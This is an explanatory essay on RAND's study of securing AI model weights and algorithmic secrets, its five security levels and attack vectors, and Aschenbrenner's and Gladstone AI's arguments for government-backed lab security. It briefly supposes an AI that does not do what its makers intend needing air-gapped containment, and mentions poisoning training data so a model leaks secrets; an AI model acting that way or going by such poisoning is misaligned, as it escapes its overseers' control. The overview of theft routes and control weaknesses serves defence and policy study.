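# RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" and Aschenbrenner's case for state-level lab security

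## The RAND report and its five security levels

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, then multiplies them by the weights and adds the results through many layers to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. The finished weights are stored in a file, which ran to terabytes for the largest models of 2024. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's restrictions.

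In May 2024 RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to protect model weights from theft. The study considered attackers ranging from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the most capable states, and defined five levels of protection to match. It judged the highest level not yet achievable. A month later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the study in arguing that only government-backed security could keep advanced models from China. RAND did not grade any named company, but other people later used its levels to do so.

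### Why RAND studied the weights

A stolen model file is valuable because it spares the thief the cost of training. Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, takes computing power, data and accumulated technical improvements. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief still needs computers to run the model and must know its architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together), which it may be possible to work out from the file.

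Sella Nevo, the lead author, also said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that theft defeats two safeguards. A company can monitor how customers use its model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the copy unmonitored and train away the refusals. Nevo thought that newer models would reduce some risks from a stolen model but not others. In a contest between states, a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, though theft might still be worth years of progress. If someone wants to use a dangerous capability once, a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce the risk.

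Weights are also more practical to protect than a company's other AI assets. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, a company can keep its copies in a few places, and most people who use the model never need to read the file. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial vendors, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Nevo and colleagues therefore set aside architecture, source code and training data, while granting that all three matter to security. They also left out possible government actions, and models whose makers publish the weights, because guarding any single copy of those weights is pointless.

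That leaves a considerable gap, because a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. These secrets are found in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identifies 44 ways to attack them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some secrets away.

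### Interviews, scores and a sorting rule

The work took more than a year, and interviews with 32 experts supplied most of the evidence. RAND spoke to:

- six government national security personnel who specialise in information security
- six prominent experts from the information security industry
- eight senior security staff at frontier labs, the companies that build models at or near the best available capability
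- six other senior staff at those labs
- four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier labs
- two experts on insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or helps others steal

Eighteen of the 32 people (31 according to the report's closing chapter) worked or had worked at a frontier lab. They knew the labs' defences first-hand, and some of them would also be affected by the study's recommendations.

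The team also read several hundred written sources, mostly to support or put in context what the interviewees told them. RAND uses "attack vector" to mean one distinct route by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. The team listed a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public.

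Experts then estimated how likely a single operation was to carry out each attack against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND showed them draft scores, took corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on, up to 5 for more than 80%. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a strict average. The team disregarded experts' claims that an attack was infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise.

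RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. For each attack vector, it found the least capable class of attacker that scored above 1 and put the defence in the level meant to stop that class. If criminals score 1 and states score 3, the defence belongs in the levels built for states. After further rounds with the experts, RAND moved some measures up or down because defences interact and the experts disagreed. One weakness of this rule is that a score of 1 can mean a nearly one-in-five chance of success, which is a high risk to accept when the file is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

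Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. Five of the six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, is listed under the firm Pattern Labs. He is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, according to its page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, so he has a commercial interest in labs taking the problem seriously. One of the two peer reviewers came from outside RAND.

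### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. The figures below come from Nevo and colleagues.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
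| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders already have access |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
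| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, and a single state can mount more than one kind. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. They reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they care about most. So whether a lab faces OC4 or OC5 depends a good deal on how badly a government wants the lab's model weights.

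Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill but a great deal of access. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs roughly the same, even though the defences only partly overlap.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders understand OC1 and OC2 attacks well because tens of thousands come to light every year, but that the uncertainty about the highest classes is huge. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the public record understates the danger, and outsiders have little way to check the OC5 scores.

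### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for instance through a less protected copy. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs to reproduce its abilities without taking its weights. The remaining four are unusual forms of access to data or networks (including air-gapped ones, which have no physical connection to outside networks), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion.

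Most of these have precedents. Nevo's example of a supplier attack was the SolarWinds breach, which began in 2019 and went unnoticed for about 14 months. Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers corrupted the updates of a widely used network-management product. Some 18,000 organisations installed them, and the attackers picked out more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments.

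None of that involved model weights, however. RAND could cite only two leaks of capable models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. By Nevo's account, neither company had guarded its files closely, and Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked. In 2024, the case that states would steal weights therefore rested on their thefts of other things. Those thefts are decent evidence of what states are able to steal, but weaker evidence of how highly they would prioritize model weights.

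RAND counted eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. Its scores point to these:

- deliberate backdoors in security products or standards
- model extraction, or reconstructing weights from a model's responses
- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of hardware security
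- armed break-in
- placement of a trained agent as a job candidate
- financial or legal leverage over the organisation itself

Military takeover would be a ninth, since it scores above 1 only at OC5. A company worried only about criminals can leave all of these out of its plans.

### What each level adds

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the class of operation it should stop, with SL1 for OC1, SL2 for OC2, and so on. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND gave each level a benchmark list of minimum measures, which it offers as guidance for security teams and does not claim is a standard.

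No level guarantees that an attack will fail. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attack, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the top-priority operations against it. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a breach. If a defence had a hypothetical 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, it would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of stopping them all, and so about a 40% chance of failing at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders both learn from earlier ones. Still, a state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year can try again after a failure.

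**SL1** is roughly the security a company gets by using modern products sensibly. The company encrypts the weights, restricts and logs access to them, requires two-factor authentication for sensitive accounts, and installs software updates within weeks.

At **SL2**, the company applies standard good practice everywhere. The weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. Staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tests the defenses by trying to break in. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND called one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

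**SL3** is designed for the possibility that an attacker is already inside. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly and must work through software that makes copying hard. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company screens its employees, hires an elite team to attack its systems using employee credentials, and keeps a security staff of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger.

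At **SL4**, the company relies on hardware instead of software for critical security functions. It keeps the weights on a physically separate system with few, tightly managed connections. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated even while a program is using it, protects the weights during operation, though RAND conceded that the technology might not yet be ready for production use. The company bans phones from the area, vets its investors, and employs about 100 security staff, who can veto product decisions.

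SL4 also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave. For example, one terabyte leaving at one megabyte a second would take about 11.6 days, giving the defender that long to notice. RAND suggested a much stricter limit, with total output from an SL4 setup not exceeding something like 5% of the size of the weights per year, so that a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief might settle for a compressed copy or the most useful part of the model, so RAND advised companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. If a company based the 5% limit on the real size, a thief could take that smaller copy in two years.

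**SL5** would move training and much research to a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes leaving it each month. A terabyte could still leave in 20 months, so security also depends heavily on the rule that several people must review and approve each transfer. Models serving customers would run inside tamperproof devices that can answer queries but cannot output the weights, similar in principle to the modules that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. RAND knew of no working example of such a device. Armed guards would watch the site, nobody would touch the system alone, and protection would match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

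RAND also set a number of independent security layers for the top three levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, the whole system fails. The number doubles at each level because of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about. A couple of layers may stop an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but leading states may have dozens. China, for example, requires researchers to report newly found flaws to the government. If an attacker had a 50% chance of breaching each layer, 25% of operations would get through two layers, about 6% through four and about 0.4% through eight. RAND did not estimate such odds, and the calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which rules out layers that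 share a supplier or an administrator.

### What RAND concluded, and where its experts split

RAND concluded that achieving SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible", and that realising all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In the summary, RAND wrote more narrowly that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers was not feasible at the time, and that the missing measures might take, for example, five years to develop and deploy. The team had avoided measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so by its account the obstacle was the many measures that nobody had yet built. RAND wrote only of government assistance. It did not propose that a government should run or guard the labs, a question outside the study's scope.

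"Securing AI Model Weights" listed eight urgent priorities, most of them achievable within about a year. They included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and starting insider threat programmes. RAND wrote that frontier AI organisations had not yet comprehensively implemented these measures, but it did not judge the labs more directly than that.

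The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo described a similar spread to Rodriguez and Harris and rejected both extremes. He argued that known breaches rule out the view that standard industry practice suffices, and that people who think defense is hopeless overlook secrets that states are known to have wanted and failed to get. This still leaves a wide range of possible views, and the SL5 benchmark is one informed guess within it. The experts argued most about the measures most harmful to productivity and workplace culture.

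Experts disagreed especially over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo leans towards the stricter view. He calculated that if a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98% sure of each, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is only a little over a third. His calculation assumes that any one of them could take the file alone, which SL3's restricted software tries to prevent. RAND therefore set different limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

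Output limits caused what RAND called a heated debate. Supporters considered them an incredibly useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they were ineffective and could not be imposed without severely harming that work. RAND kept the limits in its benchmarks but said that setting the SL4 threshold accurately would take more research.

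## Aschenbrenner's case for government-backed security

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about where AI was heading. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most skilled human work, by about 2027. He thought they might also build superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, before the end of the decade. One chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", is about stopping other countries from stealing that technology.

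### The argument in six steps

The chapter is written as a warning, but its main argument can be set out as follows:

1. AI will decide military power. Superintelligence would be decisive in any contest between states, and a lead of even a few months could matter.
2. States can steal what they make a priority. Once governments understand AGI, every intelligence agency will put AI first and will pay any price to get into the labs.
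3. The labs have the security of startups, which barely stops amateurs.
4. If China stole a model that could do AI research by itself, it could run many copies and catch up quickly. The US would lose its lead, and with it the time to make its own systems safe.
5. Secure hardware and data centres take years to design and build, and AGI may be only three or four years away.
6. A crash effort must therefore start now, with the government's help.

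Steps 1 and 4 are forecasts about technology that did not exist in 2024, so Aschenbrenner could only argue for them by extrapolation. He granted that the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China. In step 6 he claims that work must start early and that the government must be involved, but the earlier steps support only the first claim. If secure data centres take years, someone must start early, but a company could do that. He wants the government involved because it can vet employees intensively, threaten to imprison people who leak, and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack.

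Aschenbrenner proposed tightening security in stages. He thought that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean and were not making their most extreme efforts, so the labs only had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified. Companies could handle the first stage alone by copying the security practices of secretive hedge funds or Google's protection of customer data, and the government would get involved over the next couple of years. If the labs delayed, he expected that they would have to either continue with models that China could steal or pause until the security was ready and risk losing the lead.

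Two of his reasons for guarding the weights don't depend on a race with China. Terrorists or a rogue state could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, and a lab may need an air-gapped system to contain an AI that does not do what its makers intend. Someone who rejects steps 1 and 4 could still accept both reasons.

### The evidence he offered

For step 2, Aschenbrenner wrote that states "or less advanced actors" had already hacked iPhones using only a phone number, got into an air-gapped atomic weapons programme, altered Google's source code and hidden weaknesses in encryption schemes. He also wrote that zero-days take seven years on average to detect. RAND cites a similar figure, 6.9 years, from a 2017 study of how long flaws stay secret after an exploit developer finds them.

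The list covers an impressive range of abilities, but it includes only successful operations. Without a count of failures, readers can't tell from it how often a state gets something it badly wants. One entry also raises a problem for his conclusion, because hackers took 22 million security clearance files from the US government, the institution he wants to help guard the labs. He acknowledged that the government's record is imperfect but argued that nobody else has the infrastructure or skills to protect such secrets.

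Step 3 relies mostly on what Aschenbrenner had seen and heard. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that the labs did almost no background checks, and that outsiders could pick up secrets at parties or by looking through office windows. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that he had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo and that OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He therefore knew one lab first-hand but was also in a dispute with it.

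The best-documented theft in the chapter was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in March 2024. Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner took the case as proof that an employee could easily get past the controls at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI lab. He also called the theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg" of Chinese espionage.

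The courts have since supported the first reading much better than the second. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft counts stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a sentence of one year minus one day. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

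The stolen material was thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, including chip designs. The case did not involve model weights. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still succeeded, which suggests that Google's defences were weak. But it does little to support step 2, which is about what a determined state can do.

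Aschenbrenner also pointed to Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. He said it has security levels from 0 to 4 and that DeepMind placed itself at level 0. Based on how DeepMind said its levels correspond to RAND's, he wrote that a lab would need about level 1.5 to defend against well-resourced terrorists or cybercriminals, level 3 against a state like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a priority effort by the most capable states.

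A company has little reason to understate its own security, so the admission deserves some weight. But it covers only one lab, and it was Aschenbrenner, not the company, who concluded that the others were no better.

Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't secure AGI weights alone depends heavily on one unnamed person, whom he described as a high-level security expert working in the field. This expert thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert also thought that getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". Aschenbrenner didn't explain how the expert arrived at these estimates or give a range for them.

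The estimate that government could stop more than nine in ten top-priority operations is also more optimistic than RAND was about SL5, which aims only to stop most of them. Aschenbrenner's other example was Microsoft, which Russian hackers had recently breached to steal executives' emails. The breach shows that a rich company can fail to keep out a state's hackers, but a government project might fail too.

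### What he proposed, and how it differs from RAND

Aschenbrenner called RAND's 2024 study the best public resource on the subject, and gave a list of measures as a taste of what state-proof security would mean:

- fully air-gapped data centres, guarded as heavily as the most secure military bases
- the same protection for the computers that run finished models as for those that train them
- new advances in confidential computing, and extreme scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
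- all research staff working in the kind of sealed facility where US officials handle classified intelligence
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave
- approval by several people before any code runs
- intensive attempts to break in by the National Security Agency or a similar body

Much of this resembles SL5, which also includes isolated networks, armed guards and shared approvals. The clearest technical difference is in how models are protected while in use. RAND's tamperproof devices would let a protected model answer customers' queries. Aschenbrenner wanted full protection for the computers that run models because he expected them to run automated researchers, but he did not explain how an air-gapped model would serve the public.

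RAND and Aschenbrenner differ more over who should act and why. RAND described measures that companies could take, but did not name a security level that any lab must reach. Aschenbrenner did, arguing that if superintelligence is near and will decide wars, labs must be able to resist OC5 operations. A reader can accept everything in RAND's study and still reject his conclusion, for example by doubting that superintelligence is near.

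The government help that RAND thought SL5 would likely need could take many forms short of a government project, such as briefings about foreign hackers and help with vetting staff at a company that stays private. Aschenbrenner variously uses "government help", "cooperation with the government" and the expert's stronger phrase, so it is unclear from the chapter how much government control he thinks security requires.

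### Why he put algorithmic secrets first

Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner than weights did. The most important weights did not exist yet, but he thought the labs were already developing the methods for making them, and that a method stolen in 2024 would still be useful when AGI arrived. He expected the labs to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

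Aschenbrenner expected the labs to run short of internet text for training and to need new methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data (text that models produce for training). He was especially concerned about these methods and thought China would be stuck without them, however many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. At that rate, two years of progress amount to a factor of 10 and four years to a factor of 100. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and he added gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. For comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised China's computing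 costs perhaps threefold.

The rate itself is well supported. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 per year, or 10 in a little over two years and 100 in nearly four and a half.

The weaker part is the assumption that secrets alone would give American labs a lead of several years. Most of the measured progress happened while researchers were still publishing their methods, so the trend can't show how far a country would fall behind if it were cut off. Others may also find the same ideas independently. Harris and Harris credit three conceptually simple techniques with making a 2024 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, more than ten times as efficient. This supports the view that a few ideas can save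 a great deal of computing power, but DeepSeek had these techniques and published them, so American secrecy could not have kept them from China.

RAND agrees with Aschenbrenner that some secrets may be worth more than any single model, because a thief can reuse them in each new generation of models. It adds that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, a condition he treats only briefly. A thief without these resources could run stolen weights sooner than they could use a stolen method, or could sell the method to someone better equipped.

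### Whether a lab can keep its ideas secret

Aschenbrenner thought labs could protect their secrets. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet those people, separate them from one another's work and monitor them closely. His model was quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though, several people had told him, an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage.

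That comparison is limited because trading firms mainly have to worry about competitors, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument is about intelligence services. He used the example himself to show what private companies could achieve against ordinary economic espionage.

RAND's July 2026 study is the most detailed test of his view so far. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 for ten experts, took written input from ten more, and carried out follow-up interviews. To the 38 attack vectors from the study of weights it added six new ones:

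- elicitation, or drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Only the last of these needs much knowledge of AI. The experts gave the highest priority to human intelligence threats, and they worried a good deal about employees accidentally revealing information in conversation. They also judged that even the weakest attackers (OC1) could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

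RAND then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They build on the levels for weights, so a lab that wants to protect its secrets must first protect the underlying models to an appropriate level. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only the groups they need:

| Level | How the lab divides its secrets |
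|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division; basic security only |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and outsiders test each one |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and staff do the work only at approved sites |

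This is close to what Aschenbrenner recommended, and RAND agrees with him that the problem is not hopeless. But RAND is less confident that the secrets can be limited to a few people. A research team can keep some techniques to itself, but the lab can't use many others without sharing them with engineers and support staff. Researchers also often need to combine ideas from several areas, which ISL5 would largely forbid. RAND calls complete isolation of such secrets "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

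The most valuable secrets can be hard to guard. The idea behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use, is compact enough to leak through a casual conversation. At ISL5, the restrictions extend to travel and may include living on site. RAND expects protecting secrets to interfere with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the rules would apply to people's conversations and documents throughout the working day.

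The study offers little basis for judging that conflict. Among the 20 participants, RAND counted four people with expertise in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how many researchers must share an idea to make progress. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the most advanced physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost.

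Aschenbrenner considers it obvious that the national interest requires high-grade protection for secrets. RAND lets each organisation decide which secrets to protect and how strongly, and takes no position on whether spreading a particular idea would do more harm than good.

### Gladstone AI's plan for a national project

Others soon took up the idea of a state project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI published the results of a 12-month investigation into how such a project might work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, special forces operators and data-centre builders. They used RAND's SL5 as a starting point and cited Aschenbrenner's essays as an influence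 on the debate.

They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, as a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence had told them. They recommended assuming that China already knew all the labs' algorithmic secrets. They also repeated statements from lab insiders, gathered for an earlier investigation, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If those statements are true, they would settle step 2 of Aschenbrenner's argument, but they published no technical evidence of any particular theft.

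A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and did nothing for months. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it describes specific failures that OpenAI could confirm or deny. Harris and Harris also reported that most of the labs had improved their security somewhat since early 2024.

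The interviews gave Aschenbrenner's claim about lead times some independent support. A security expert who often worked with the labs estimated that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years under current conditions. Reaching SL5 would almost certainly require building data centres from scratch. A former Mossad operative said that even people who knew both cybersecurity and RAND's report underestimated how hard SL5 would be.

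Harris and Harris also identified a risk of sabotage, which RAND's study of theft did not cover. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator described an attack costing under $30,000 that could shut down a $2 billion facility, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Many data centre parts also come from China, which could tamper with them or delay their delivery.

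They recommended that:

- intelligence agencies regularly tell the labs what foreign hackers are doing
- the National Security Agency work directly with every frontier lab on its defences
- people who have carried out state attacks help to design new data centres
- the US make more of its own critical components
- the government create a faster and more thorough clearance process, with a way to admit foreign researchers
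- sensitive research move to new sites far from cities

The proposal on clearances responds to a difficulty that Aschenbrenner barely discussed. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. They described how Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives in China, and accepted that strict vetting would lose the US some of its best researchers.

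They went further than Aschenbrenner into the practical details, but left open whether the government should nationalise the labs, hire them as contractors or offer them incentives. Several of their recommendations would be possible without a national project. They did not expect to make a data centre impregnable either, so they suggested making attacks difficult enough that the US could identify the attacker and threaten to retaliate.

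## Objections on feasibility, cost and the race with China

Some sceptics go further than Harris and Harris and doubt that a lab could keep its weights from a determined state at all. Other critics think trying would hold back research too much, or that treating AI as a race with China is itself dangerous.

### Is state-proof security possible?

In an online debate about AI security, a former security professional argued that state-proof security does not exist and that nobody can protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years. The sceptic added that RAND's measures leave out several standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. They would instead adopt something weaker and call it equivalent, as the sceptic had often seen clients do.

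The reply was to define state-proof security more narrowly, as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. "Top-priority" means that the theft is among the three or so cyberattacks the state cares about most that year, not that it matters as much as the regime's survival.

The sceptic still thought 80% was out of reach. Even if a lab achieved it, the chance of keeping the weights secure would fall from 80 to 90% over two years to between 57 and 77% over five, assuming a constant rate of risk. That might be enough to hold a lead through a critical period, but not to keep a secret indefinitely. The person who offered the definition also expected that labs might soon face attacks of unprecedented effort and need stronger protection.

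RAND's own experts disagreed just as widely, and nobody has tested an SL5 system against a real OC5 operation, so the numbers on both sides are guesses. The point about what companies will accept is easier to check. At SL5, for example, RAND would have a lab use only software it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. AI researchers rely on many tools, some maintained by independent developers in their spare time. A lab could write replacements, but new tools with few users tend to have more undiscovered flaws, and the engineers hired to write them would be more potential insider threats.

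The SL5 Task Force is trying to settle the question by working out what such a system would need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a non-profit effort with over 50 participants, including lab decision-makers, chip providers and data centre operators. Its co-lead, Thiergart (2025), said in the May talk *Security* that its mission was to make it possible for US labs to deploy SL5 within three years. She thought that the labs needed the infrastructure in one to two years and that the work was starting about three years late. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a team now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, which aims to show how to build secure ones by 2028.

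The SL5 Task Force's published standard (2026) aims to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This requires identifying the work that must start years ahead, such as designing buildings and chips, and doing it before anyone knows whether the labs will need it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, similarly called for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all of them, so that the US could protect AI systems from the most capable states if that became strategically important.

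The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), dated March 2026, adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI. Thiergart wrote that some requirements approximate government capabilities where private measures may fall short, and that government involvement "may ultimately be necessary". This position is close to RAND's and more cautious than Aschenbrenner's.

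Several parts of the design do not exist yet, including sufficiently secure chips. The standard's chapter on *Security Architecture* describes how Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many labs use to train and run models, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who compromised that processor could undermine both protections. Chip makers' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks, which SL5 has to withstand, and current chips can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to steal the weights. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC avoids relying on a separate processor by having the AI chip protect its own memory, but it is still far from a supply of finished chips.

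Training across several sites may be even harder. Under the standard, large data transfers must use physical media, such as drives, unless engineers find a way to secure the network links. The chapter *Open Questions* acknowledges that this could severely limit or rule out training one model in several places at once. It also leaves open whether secure chips will arrive in time. In her talk, Thiergart said it was also uncertain whether a lab could keep running models for users at all at SL5.

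These engineering problems are unsolved, but none of them proves that SL5 is impossible. They make it very unlikely that a lab could have the full set of protections by 2027, when Aschenbrenner expected AGI. But they also support his point about lead times, since a lab that waits for a clear threat before starting work on the chips and buildings will be too late.

### Do governments keep secrets better?

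Aschenbrenner's case for government help assumes that governments are better than companies at protecting secrets. Their record is mixed. He mentions the theft of 22 million clearance files himself, and the Associated Press' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026) reports another breach, though it relies on one anonymous source. The CIA keeps its most important secrets on other systems, so this breach is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

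At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as his source. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported both Warner's claim and a milder version from an unnamed US official. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with intelligence agencies to test its Mythos model on highly secure government systems. The model found certain flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

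Neither account is certain, because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him and the official was anonymous. In both accounts, a model quickly found weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems, but the accounts differ on whether it broke in. An outside attacker would also have to reach those systems first, which an invited tester may not have to do. Still, the episode is evidence against assuming that classified systems have no easily found flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests that attackers could do something similar with other models. Agencies that run such tests can also fix the flaws they find.

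Government security practices may not suit an AI lab even where they work. Thiergart argued that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that labs depend on foreign staff they can't replace, and that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also argued that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site and that there isn't time to bring the supply chain to the US. Harris and Harris had pointed out that chip fabrication and packaging happen mostly in Taiwan, and thought a project could reduce the risk of tampered parts only by making difficult trade-offs.

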